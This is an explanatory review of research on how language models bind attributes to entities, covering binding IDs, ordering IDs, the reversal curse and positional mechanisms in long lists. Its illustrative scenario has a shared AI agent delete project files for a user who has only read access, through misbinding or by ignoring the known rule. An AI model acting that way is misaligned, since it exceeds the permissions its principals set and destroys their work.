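# Variable binding failures in language models and their consequences for reasoning about agents

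## What is variable binding, and what counts as a failure?

Variable binding means attaching a value to the thing it belongs to. In a computer program, the line "x = 3" binds the value 3 to the variable x, and the machine stores the value at a memory address so it can retrieve it later. Reading requires something similar. If a text gives the jobs and home towns of several people, a reader has to remember which facts belong to whom in order to answer questions about any one of them. Language models have to do this too, and they sometimes fail. These failures matter more now that models work as agents, sending messages and changing files for several people at once.

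Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, illustrate the problem with a short passage in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer "Bangkok" when asked which city Bob lives in, a model must combine the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand with the pairing of Bob and Thailand. It learned the fact in training and stores it in its weights, the numbers that training fixed. The pairing exists only in this passage, and the next passage may put Bob in France, so the model has to build the pairing while reading, in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes for each input.

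A reader who remembered only that the passage mentions Alice, Bob, France and Thailand could not tell it apart from the version with the two countries swapped, and would have to guess between Bangkok and Paris.

Alice and Bob are *entities*, which are people or things mentioned in a text. An *attribute* is anything that belongs to an entity, such as a country, a colour, a belief, a remark or a permission. A *binding* is the link between an entity and an attribute, and a *misbinding* is an error in which the model links an attribute from the context to the wrong entity.

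Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, give the missing ingredient a size. They work with image models, which often give one object's features to another. Their feature code F records which features occur anywhere in a scene, and their object code O records which combinations occur. O settles F, but F does not settle O: red, blue, square and circle fit a red square with a blue circle, and equally a blue square with a red circle. The binding information in a model's internal representation Z, beyond what the features explain, is then

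I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For Alice and Bob, with both pairings equally likely, the four words leave exactly one bit open. For n people with one country each there are n! pairings, so four people already leave log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. Each new person adds two words to the list, while the number of possible pairings multiplies.

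### From coloured letters to neural networks

Psychologists knew the problem from human vision. Anne Treisman's *Visual Coding of Features and Objects* describes an experiment in which people saw a display of digits and coloured letters for about a fifth of a second. They had to report the digits first, then any letters they had seen and their colours. On about a third of trials they paired a colour with the wrong letter, nearly as often as they got a pairing right. Treisman called these errors illusory conjunctions. She proposed that the visual system registers colours and shapes separately, and that attention to a location joins them. The original paper, which she wrote with Hilary Schmidt in 1982 (*Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*), also mentions matching voices to speakers, which is close to what a model does with a group chat.

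*Demystifying visual awareness* disputes that explanation. It attributes the errors to the difficulty of doing two tasks at once, and points out that the experimenters adjusted the display time until the task was neither too easy nor impossible. Under either explanation, the viewers reported a colour and a shape that were both in the display, but combined them wrongly.

The psychologist Nancy Kanwisher noted that binding is trivial for a system that manipulates symbols but a serious challenge for a connectionist network, which computes with many simple connected units. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had used this problem to argue against such networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. A network might represent "John loves Mary" by switching on three units: John-as-subject, loves, and Mary-as-object. This works for one sentence, but if the network represents "Bill hates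 Sally" at the same time, the six active units could also mean that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary, because the Mary-as-object unit doesn't specify whether someone loves her or hates her. Adding a unit for each complete combination, such as being the one who loves Mary, would remove the ambiguity, but the network would then need about as many units as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the alternative, giving the representations internal structure, abandons the connectionist position and uses the network as hardware for a symbolic machine.

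Two years later Paul Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, offered a way to put the structure into the numbers themselves. Each variable gets a vector (a list of numbers), each value gets another, and the network binds them by multiplying every number in one with every number in the other. The results for all pairs are then added up. Let Alice be (1, 0) and Bob (0, 1), and let France be (1, 0) and Thailand (0, 1). The passage becomes

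France ⊗ Alice + Thailand ⊗ Bob = [1 0; 0 1],

with the semicolon separating the rows of the matrix. The swapped passage becomes [0 1; 1 0], so the two no longer look alike. Multiplying the first matrix by Bob's vector returns (0, 1), which is Thailand.

In this scheme, one person's facts can also leak into another's. If Bob's vector were (0.6, 0.8), it would overlap with Alice's, and the same lookup would return Thailand plus 0.6 of France. A corrected lookup can remove this leakage if the people's vectors are linearly independent, but that is impossible when there are more people than dimensions.

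Smolensky described a way to design a network. Nobody designed current language models this way, but they seem to have learned something similar. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, replaced internal vectors in language models with vectors from a tensor-product formula and found that the models' behaviour stayed largely the same. They found such structure in all seven large models they examined. They could also edit it. After they made one change to the representation of a sentence about a clever doctor who helped a lawyer, the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula also worked for combinations missing from the data it was fitted to, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. That counts against the idea that the network must store a separate unit for every combination.

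This structure may come from what a network learns rather than from its design. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on strings of arbitrary tokens that followed the pattern "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". They then edited the internal identifier that linked an entity to its attribute and counted how often the answer changed to the other attribute. It changed every time, both in a transformer, the standard design for language models, and in a much simpler network. This result depended on variety in the training data. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, the answer changed 23% of the time, while with all the larger vocabularies the rate was at or near 100%. These are toy networks, and the result may not carry over to large models trained on many kinds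 of text at once, but it suggests that a network learns to bind when it has no easier way to predict its training data correctly.

### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it keeps a vector, which starts as the sum of a code for the token and a code for its position. The model's layers then add to this vector one after another, and the running total is called the *residual stream*. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, compare it to a computer's read/write memory, because one layer can write information into part of the vector and a later layer can read it out.

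Information moves between tokens only through *attention*. An attention head multiplies the residual stream x at each token by three learned matrices to get a query (xW_Q), a key (xW_K) and a value (xW_V), in the notation of *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a folder and the value like the folder's contents. The head compares each token's query with the keys at that token and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and copies the values to that token in those proportions.

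Attention in these models only goes backwards, so the vector at "Thailand" can include information about Bob, who came earlier, but the vector at "Bob" can't include information about Thailand. The model therefore has to link Bob to Thailand later, when it processes the question and retrieves a country. In the simplest kind of misbinding, the matching step gives too much weight to "France", and the copying step then outputs the wrong country even though the copying itself works correctly.

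Researchers have two main ways to check such stories. The stronger is *activation patching*, also called an interchange intervention. Feng and Steinhardt's version goes like this:

1. Run the model on the passage about Alice and Bob and save its activations.
2. Run it on a second passage, for instance one in which Carol lives in the capital of Italy and Dan in the capital of Japan.
3. Overwrite the activations at "France" with those at "Italy", and leave everything else as it was.
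4. Ask the questions again.

If the model now answers that Alice lives in Rome and still answers that Bob lives in Bangkok, the overwritten activations carried Alice's country and the model used them. If no answer changes, those activations had no causal role in this task.

The other tool is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from the model's internal state. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses a standard form, logistic regression, which multiplies the vector by learned weights and converts the result into a probability. One could train such a probe to tell from the vector at "Thailand" whether its owner was the first or the second person in the passage. High accuracy would show that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière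 and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right equipment, you might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. A probe may likewise find the correct pairing inside a model that goes on to answer with the wrong one.

### Ana, Ben and the old files

Countries and colours are convenient for experiments, but an agent also has to bind other things, such as permissions and beliefs. Suppose that Ana and Ben work on the same project and share an AI agent that can run commands in the project's folder. The agent's context, meaning all the text the model has in front of it, includes these facts: Ana is allowed to delete the project files, but Ben is only allowed to read them. A backup is still running. Ben believes that it has finished, but Ana knows that it has not. Ben then writes, "delete the old files".

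The agent first has to bind the utterance to its speaker. The model receives Ana's and Ben's messages as tokens in one sequence, and a name or label may be the only thing that distinguishes them.

A model also has to bind beliefs and intentions to the people who hold them. Ben thinks there is a finished backup, which may be why he considers it safe to delete anything. The model has to attribute that belief to Ben, rather than to Ana, and not treat it as a fact about the backup. Ben is also the one who wants the files gone, so an agent that later writes to Ana about "the files you wanted removed" has attributed his intention to her.

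Last comes the permission. "May delete" is in the context, and so is Ben, but the two do not belong together.

To handle the request correctly, the agent has to identify Ben as the sender and then connect him to read-only access. It can fail at the first step by attributing the message to Ana and applying her permission, or at the second by recognizing that Ben wrote the message but giving him Ana's permission. The agent deletes the files in both cases, and the log of deleted files would look the same.

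### When is an error a misbinding?

An error is a misbinding only if the right information was in the context and the model attached it to the wrong party. Several other errors are easy to confuse with misbinding because they could also end with the old files gone or someone misinformed about the backup.

Guessing at missing information is not a binding failure. If nobody told the agent what Ben is allowed to do, and it assumes that he may delete files, it has guessed, because it was given no permissions to bind to him.

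A request may be ambiguous. Suppose Ana, who does have permission, asks for the deletion, and the folder contains both last year's drafts and an archive named "old". The agent deletes the drafts, but she meant the archive. The agent should probably have asked which she meant, but her words fit both.

A model can attach every fact to the right entity and still draw a wrong inference. Suppose Ana tells an agent that the backup started at noon and takes three hours, and at two o'clock the agent tells her that it must have finished. The agent has the right backup and the right times but got the arithmetic wrong.

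Binding failures are harder to judge when they involve identity. Suppose Ben types his message on Ana's unlocked laptop. The *harness*, the software around the model that assembles its input and runs its commands, labels the message as Ana's, and the agent deletes the files. The model bound the message to the person named in the context, so the failure was that nobody verified who was typing. If Ben had signed the message with his own name, the case would be less clear, because the context would also have contained evidence that he was the speaker.

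Finally, the agent may understand the rule and ignore it. For example, it might write in its reasoning that Ben has read-only access and then run the delete command. If the written reasoning reflects what drove the action, every binding was correct, and better binding would not have prevented the deletion.

In another borderline case, the agent does what the latest message asks without considering the permissions in its context. It has overlooked Ben's permission without giving him Ana's. Making Ana read-only as well and resending Ben's message can help distinguish the two errors. If the agent now refuses, Ana's permission probably allowed the earlier deletion, either because the agent gave it to Ben or because it took the message for hers. If the agent still deletes the files, her permission was not what allowed the deletion.

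A model can also answer correctly without binding variables. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on 17-line programs in which one variable points to another, up to four steps deep, and the model must find the value at the end of the chain. Partway through training, it was right 56% of the time, mostly because it had learned to answer with a number from the first or second line. It later learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy rose above 99.9%. When there are only two people to choose from, such as Ana and Ben, a model that binds nothing can be right half the time by guessing at random.

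## How does a transformer mark which attribute belongs to which entity?

When a model answers reliably that Bob lives in Bangkok, something in its activations must connect Bob to Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model connects them through abstract tags, which they call *binding IDs*, rather than by writing Bob's name into the vector at "Thailand". In their account, the model gives Alice and France one tag and Bob and Thailand another. To answer a question about Bob, it finds the country whose tag matches his.

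### Moving vectors between passages and positions

The main experiment, the capitals task, uses passages like the one about Alice and Bob. The prompt ends with "Bob lives in the city of", so the next word should be the answer. Most of the results come from LLaMA-30B, an open model Meta released in 2023.

If the only relevant information in a country's vector is the country and a tag, the vector should work just as well in a different passage. Feng and Steinhardt call this *factorizability*. They tested it by patching the vector for Italy, Carol's country in one passage, over the vector for France, Alice's country in another. If the Italy vector contained Carol's name, the patch should leave Alice without a country. Under the tag account, the vector carries the tag for the first pair in a passage, which is also Alice's tag, so the model should now say that Alice lives in Rome. The model's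 answers followed the tag account. When the experimenters replaced both the person and the country, the model placed the new person in the new country's capital. Asked about the person who had been replaced, it gave roughly equal probabilities to all the candidate answers.

The link between Bob and Thailand barely depends on where the two words stand in the text, a property called *position independence*. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA models, which apply position inside attention by rotating each query and key according to where its token stands, rather than adding a position code to each vector at the start as older transformers do. Changing the rotation therefore makes a vector appear to stand somewhere else without altering its contents. They moved the vectors of the two people past each other in small steps until they had traded places, then did the same with the countries.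 The answers barely changed, though they should have swapped if position carried the binding.

Moving a country later in the passage did make it slightly more probable, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias rather than part of the binding, because the rotation tends to weaken attention to distant tokens and subtracting each country's average advantage recovers the right answers. Still, a bias toward recent items could plausibly affect the answer when two tags are hard to tell apart.

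### Exchanging the tags

The model seems to attach the tag in about the simplest way a network could, by adding it. For an attribute a and an entity e in pair k,

representation of a = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

representation of e = f_E(e) + b_E(k),

where f encodes the content, such as "France" or "Alice", and b encodes the tag. People and countries have separate b vectors, so a "shared" tag is really a matching pair of vectors.

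In this example with invented numbers, the first two entries in a country's vector encode which country it is, and the third encodes its tag. Then f_A(France) = (1, 0, 0), f_A(Thailand) = (0, 1, 0), b_A(1) = (0, 0, 1) and b_A(2) = (0, 0, −1). France is in the first pair and Thailand is in the second, so their full vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1). Exchanging the two b vectors changes France's vector to (1, 0, −1) and Thailand's to (0, 1, 1). Bob still has the tag of the second pair, which now matches France's, so the model should answer that Bob lives in Paris, even though the passage has not changed.

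In a real model, b_A(1) is always combined with the representation of some country, so it can't be measured directly. But exchanging the tags requires only the difference b_A(2) − b_A(1). Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples by subtracting the average vector of countries in first pairs from the average vector of countries in second pairs. The same countries appear in both places, so the content cancels out and the difference between the tags remains. To make the exchange, they added this difference to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's.

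The table gives the share of answers that fit the original passage.

| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Scores near zero mean that the model gave each person the other's city almost every time. A model that had lost track of the pairing would score about 0.5, because the measure compares only the two candidates. Exchanging both sets of tags made them match again and restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, with accuracy at 0.97 or higher.

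The altered links also affect further reasoning. In a harder version of the task, the model is also told that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, and must say which colour Elizabeth likes. LLaMA-65B correctly answered 73% of questions about one of the two people and 79% about the other. Exchanging tags on one side lowered both figures to between 24% and 28%. The method also worked when three things belonged together, as when Carol from Italy likes arts but Carol from Japan likes hunting. Three-way links are closer to what an agent needs, since a permission usually connects a person, an action and a file.

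### A space of tags, and a task without them

Vectors other than the ones a model normally uses can also work as tags. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt first gave both pairs the same tag, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added new vectors, made by mixing the tag differences from a passage with three people. Many of these mixtures restored accuracy, including some with negative coefficients. The model was right about half the time when the two new tags were close together, and reliable when they were far apart. The tags therefore seem to occupy a continuous region, the *binding subspace*, and misbinding could arise when two parties' tags are too close together.

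The same tags work in different tasks. Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags in a capitals task with three people, where guessing gives 0.33, and put in tags from elsewhere:

- Tags from the capitals task itself restored accuracy to 0.88.
- Tags from sentences of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" restored it to 0.87, so the tag can't just mark which words share a clause.
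- Tags from a task about who likes which food gave 0.80, and tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71.
- Tags from short biographies, where the attribute is a whole sentence rather than one token, gave only 0.47.

They found tags in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and exchanging them worked better in larger models.

Feng and Steinhardt found a different mechanism in a multiple-choice task. The prompt listed two options, "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review, and the model had to answer with the right letter. They used Tulu-13B, an instruction-tuned model, because LLaMA-30B could not do the task. They prepared a second prompt with the letters swapped and copied over only its vectors at the last token of each option word ("ative", for example) and the space after it. The text at those tokens and the order of the options were the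 same in both prompts, so if the model bound with tags, its answers should not have changed. But the answers almost completely switched. The vector at each option evidently contained its letter, a kind of link that the capitals experiments had ruled out for Alice and France. Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*. An account of how a model binds in one format may therefore fail in another, even one as simple as a list of two options.

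### Tags that follow the order of mention

In the capitals task, a pair's tag could be little more than a count of its position in the text. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that binding depends largely on such a count. Their passages put seven objects in seven boxes: the coffee is in Box Z, the stone in Box M, the map in Box H, and so on. The prompt ends with "Box Z contains the". They collected the vectors at the box's letter in this final phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one direction tracked the order in which the boxes appeared in the text. They call a box's place in this order its *ordering ID*.

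They then moved the vector for Box Z along that direction. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". Three steps still gave "map", and four gave "string", skipping "coat", which comes between them in the order. Each place in the order corresponds to a range of positions along the direction, so steps of a fixed size can land in the same range twice or skip one.

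This is compatible with position independence because order of mention is different from token position. Adding "I will find out that" before "the apple is in Box E" moves the apple several tokens later, but it is still the first object mentioned. Dai and colleagues added openings of many lengths and found that a box's location along the direction had almost no correlation with the number of extra tokens, but a strong correlation with the box's order. They also padded the text so that boxes mentioned in different orders appeared at the same token position, and the direction still separated them.

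The timing of the change also matters. Feng and Steinhardt moved the vectors after the model had read the passage and written the tags into them. The model may assign tags in the order that items appear in the passage, but moving a vector afterwards doesn't change its tag.

Two things can have matching ordering IDs without belonging together. Dai and colleagues rewrote their passages so that the objects and boxes were scattered around, with no object in any box. Along this direction, the order of the objects still matched the order of the boxes almost as strongly as in the original passages. A model that relied on order alone would pair the second object with the second box even if the text did not connect them.

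A single count is also not enough when each person has several attributes, as Ana and Ben do. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied longer texts of this kind with Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. In one, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They found that the vector at each city encodes two indices, one for the person and one for the relation. The cities form a grid when plotted on these two axes, and Berlin falls in the cell for "second person, second relation". When they moved Berlin's vector across this plane, the model's score for "Berlin" was highest in the right cell and fell smoothly outside it. Disturbing the vectors along these axes lowered accuracy sharply, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

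The relation index is also more than a count. It persisted when Dai and colleagues shuffled the order of the later people's attributes, and relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", had similar representations. If nearby cells are as easy to confuse as nearby tags, then "may read" and "may edit" would be easier to mix up than "may read" and "lives in". The researchers did not test this prediction or trace how the model builds the grid, and their texts were machine-generated.

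A model can use more than order. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the positional signal becomes unreliable in the middle of a long context, where other mechanisms help. There is also evidence linking faulty tags to mistakes, though it comes from models that process images. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that such models index objects by location and traced binding errors directly to failures of this indexing. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a related ordering signal, and amplifying it corrected binding failures on natural images.

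### How the ability develops in training

Wu and colleagues trained a small transformer on 17-line programs and watched a binding mechanism develop. A program might contain the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q among irrelevant assignments, and the model then has to give the value of z.

For the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer is a number, and it was right about 12% of the time. Between steps 1,200 and 14,000, it came to rely on the early lines. It was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1, and about 65% of the time when the answer was on line 2. This shortcut worked well because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. In a third phase, from about step 34,000, accuracy jumped to near-perfect.

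To see what had changed, Wu and colleagues replaced the number at the start of the chain, such as the 8 in b = 8, and patched the resulting activations into the original run one place at a time. In the finished network, the number usually moved along the chain from b = 8 to the end of q = b, then to the end of z = q, and finally to the question. The vector at the right-hand side of a line held the number and the variable's name in separate groups of dimensions. Patching just one of these groups had the intended effect 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names. Storing the name next to the value is closer to direct binding than to an abstract tag, so a network can evidently learn to bind without using binding IDs.

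The fully trained network still used the shortcut. When the answer was on line 1, the network often sent it straight to the output after the first layer, and followed the chain only when the shortcut would have failed. Tests therefore have to include examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Whether such shortcuts work during training depends on the data. Li and Webb varied how predictable the words were, as well as the vocabulary of their toy networks. At first, any token in their entity-attribute task could be either an entity or an attribute. When they fixed each token's role, exchanging the internal identifier changed the answer only 44% of the time, down from 100%. Roles are partly predictable in ordinary text too, because "Alice" is far more often an entity than an attribute. Large models still have strong tags, perhaps because their training text is so varied in other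 ways.

In the toy transformer, two attention heads in the first layer picked up the identifier of the entity in the question, and heads in later layers then retrieved that entity's attribute. When a later token uses a stored pointer in this way to fetch information from an earlier one, researchers call it a *lookback*.

In a second task, Li and Webb showed the network a pattern such as "cat dog dog" and then "sun moon", which it should continue with "moon". With a vocabulary of only 50 tokens, a 12-layer network soon reached 95% accuracy, but changing its internal representation of the pattern didn't affect its answers until it had trained for about 6.5 times as many steps. A two-layer network took longer to become accurate, but by the time it did, the same change worked 96% of the time. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution that the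 larger one had found first. In both studies, a network could do well on its task long before it had the general mechanism.

### Facts stored in the weights

Models handle facts learned in training differently from facts in the prompt. A model that learned in training that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone may be unable to name Mary Stone's husband. Researchers call this the *reversal curse*. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) contrasts it with models' flexible use of facts in a prompt.

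Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that the reversal curse is also a kind of binding problem. It differs from misbinding because the fact is not in the context. In their account, models are good at *perceptual binding*, such as joining "Tom" and "Smith" into one person, but have trouble with *conceptual binding*, which would join everything a model learns about Tom into one connected piece of knowledge.

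To test this, Wang and Sun trained small transformers on both directions of the facts about one group of people and only one direction for another group, then asked for the missing direction. At first, each person was a single learned vector with no name. The networks did well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. (This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first in the model's ranking, and 0.5 if it always comes second.) Then they gave everyone a first name and a surname, with each name shared by ten people. Accuracy on the missing direction was 0.0%.

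They offer two reasons for the difference. One is inconsistency. The network recognizes "Tom Smith" in its lower layers when it reads the name, but produces it in its upper layers when Tom is the answer, and nothing forces the two representations to agree. The other is entanglement, which they derive from the way training updates the weights. Let a and b be the vectors for two people, and let α and β be the activity that their names produce in the layer below. One training step with step size η then changes a by

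Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b,

where L is the training error. The first term corrects a. The second is a correction meant for b, and it leaks into a whenever the two patterns overlap. If α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² = 2 and α·β = 1, so b's correction reaches a with half the weight of a's own. Two people with similar names could interfere with each other in this way, even if they had nothing else in common.

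Wang and Sun then changed the network so that it predicted the vector for a person instead of the tokens of a name. This addressed the inconsistency, and the network began to reverse facts. Its performance fell as they added layers or let more people share a name, as the entanglement account predicts, and adding a memory layer that keeps names apart improved it considerably. These results support the diagnosis, but the repairs are not a general solution because they depend on knowing in advance where the network represents each person, and the memory layer also assumes that everyone has exactly one name.

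Two papers explain the reversal failure without appealing to binding. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on forward facts alone leaves the weights for the reverse facts at zero. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failure to the left-to-right order of training. In its experiments, the failure did not come from misunderstanding inverse relations, and it largely disappeared when training included both orders. Order surely matters, but it doesn't explain Wang and Sun's comparison. They trained networks on both directions of many facts and one direction of the rest, with and without names, and the networks failed only when there were names.

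Other training methods can also teach a model to answer the reversed question, though apparently without linking the two directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained models to fill in hidden parts of each fact. On facts about fictional celebrities, this raised accuracy on the reversed question from near zero to 45% in Gemma 3 4B, and a BERT model trained in a similar way reached 86%. Accuracy fell back to 0% when training never asked for the person who answers the reversed question. The models' representations of a fact and its reverse stayed far apart. In Gemma, a linear probe could not tell whether a step between two representations led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. A nonlinear connection remains possible, but the simplest reading is that the model had stored "Tom's wife is Mary" and "Mary's husband is Tom" as two separate facts.

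## Why do models mix up entities when there are many of them?

Feng and Steinhardt mostly used passages with two or three people, where a tag for "first" or "second" is enough to find the right attribute. Longer lists are harder. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger studied lists of three to 20 groups of entities and reported that models combine three ways of finding an answer, only one of which relies on position in the list. They tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their ten tasks involved things like objects in boxes and musicians with their instruments. They ran all ten on two of the models and a smaller selection on the rest.

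### Three ways to find an answer

Take the passage "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by the question "What does Tim love?" A model could get to "tea" in three ways:

- The *positional mechanism* uses the place in the list. Tim is in the fourth pair, so the model retrieves whatever is loved in the fourth pair. This is retrieval by ordering ID.
- The *lexical mechanism* uses the name. The model looks for the item that it has stored together with "Tim".
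- The *reflexive mechanism* uses a pointer to the answer itself. An earlier step has already located "tea", and the model follows the pointer to that token and copies the word.

All three give the same answer here, so the researchers needed a second passage to tell them apart: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They saved the residual stream at the last token of this prompt, in the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. Then they patched it into the same place in the run on the first passage, replacing the information the model would have used to find Tim's drink.

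| Mechanism | What the patch carries | Answer about the first passage |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

The model would also output "pie" if the patch contained the finished answer rather than a pointer to it. To rule this out, the researchers changed the second passage so that its answer was a word missing from the first, such as "cod". The patched model did not output "cod". This is what we would expect if the patch contained a pointer, because the word it pointed to was not in the first passage. The model did output "cod" when they patched one layer later, after it had retrieved its answer.

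### Why models need the pointer

A pointer may seem like a detour when the model could simply look up the name. But looking up a word only works if the answer comes after it. Consider "Tim loves tea. Who loves tea?" For the lexical mechanism to find Tim, the vector at "Tim" would have to contain "tea". Attention only goes backwards, so the model can't put it there. Instead, it takes three steps:

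1. At "tea" in the passage, it looks back at "Tim" and stores a pointer to that token.
2. At "tea" in the question, it looks back at the earlier "tea" and picks up the pointer.
3. At the end of the question, it follows the pointer to "Tim".

If this is right, the order of the words within each group should determine which mechanism the model uses. That is what happened in tests with three entities per group. Gemma 2 2B relied mainly on the pointer when the answer came first in its group, mainly on the name when the answer came last, and on both when it was in the middle.

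The researchers interrupted the second step by stopping the word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence. When the answer came first, this reduced accuracy to 6%. But accuracy was still 90% when the answer came last, even if they stopped that word from attending to any of the entities in the passage.

### Position blurs in the middle of a list

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the patched answer when the patch pointed to the first or last group, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle of the list. Many of the other answers followed the name or the pointer. Answers that fitted none of the three mechanisms clustered around the position in the patch. For example, when the patch pointed to the tenth group, the model was more likely to name something from the ninth or eleventh than from the third.

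A linear probe could easily identify the first and last groups from their activation vectors. The vectors of the middle groups overlapped, and overlapped more as the list grew, which is why the model mixed them up.

The researchers then wrote a formula for the score that a patched model gives to the item in group i:

score(i) = w_P · N(i; p, σ²) + w_L · [i = l] + w_R · [i = r].

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and the w's are weights fitted to the data. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the name and the pointer each support exactly one group. Position instead contributes a bell curve N centred on p, with a spread σ that is narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. With a spread of 0.5, a neighbouring group gets 14% as much support from position as the right one. With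 a spread of 2, it gets 88%. (These two spreads are invented for illustration.)

For Gemma 2 2B on the music task, the formula's predictions agreed with the model's probabilities at 0.95, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no overlap. A formula that used position alone, with no spread, scored 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability. A formula with all three mechanisms but no spread scored 0.85. The 0.95 score describes the model's behavior after patching, and doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of the model's everyday mistakes.

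Longer lists also make longer texts, so either could have caused the blurring. To separate the two, the researchers added filler sentences to the shorter lists until they were as long as a list of 20. The results stayed close to those without filler, so the number of entities mattered more than the number of words. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and position carried almost no information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

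### Which errors appear in ordinary use?

The patched models gave wrong answers because the patch made the mechanisms disagree. The mechanisms normally select the same group, and a precise signal from the name or the pointer can make up for an imprecise one from position. When the researchers made position agree with one of the other two, Gemma 2 2B consistently chose the item that both mechanisms selected.

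Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, show that a model can answer almost every question correctly even where its positional mechanism is weak. They used lists of ten groups, on which Gemma 2 2B answered more than 98% of questions correctly, and analysed only the correct answers. Position reliably predicted the patched model's behaviour for the first three groups and the last one, but not for the six in between, where the model reached the correct answers by other means.

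Errors should therefore appear when the sharper signals also weaken. The model might then answer with a neighbouring entity's attribute, do worse on entities in the middle of the list, or confuse entities with similar names.

A model that mixes up entities should tend to return a neighbour's attribute, and intervention experiments provide good evidence for this prediction. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), researchers erased a tag at one object in CodeLlama-13B, and about 80% of the resulting errors named an object one position away. Evidence from ordinary text is thinner. *TimeStampEval* (2025) found that models asked to retrieve timestamps from a text tended to be off by exactly one sentence. It also cites a test in which Yi-34B-200K often returned a nearby value instead of the one requested. Both results fit the prediction, but a model could miss by one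 sentence without having bound anything to the wrong entity.

Wrong-owner errors can also be rare. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 54 models on items whose values changed repeatedly, and found that fewer than 1% of errors were values from another item's history. The models far more often gave an outdated value of the right item, or no value.

Models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long context, an effect called "lost in the middle". *Mixing Mechanisms* suggests this could happen because the lexical mechanism weakens and the positional one becomes increasingly blurry. That is plausible, but models could also do badly in the middle because they fail to retrieve anything useful. Confirming the paper's explanation would require showing that the wrong answers in tests of this effect come from neighbouring entities.

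**Similar entities.** A model that searches by name should have trouble when the names are similar. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) tested this without patching by hiding four keys in a long text and asking the model for the number paired with one of them. Each key was four hyphenated words, such as "daughter-others-prop-sudo", and each number had seven digits. The experiment varied how many words the four keys shared.

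The experiment compared small models with 665 million parameters that differed in how they handle position. One encoded position in every layer, as Llama 3.1 does. Another encoded it only in the layers that attend to a short stretch of nearby text, not in those that attend to the whole context. The table shows accuracy in contexts of 32,000 tokens, where guessing among the four numbers would give 25%.

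| Words shared by all four keys | Position in every layer | Position only in nearby-text layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.8% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 91.8% | 67.6% |
| 2 | 82.6% | 46.8% |
| 3 | 67.6% | 38.6% |

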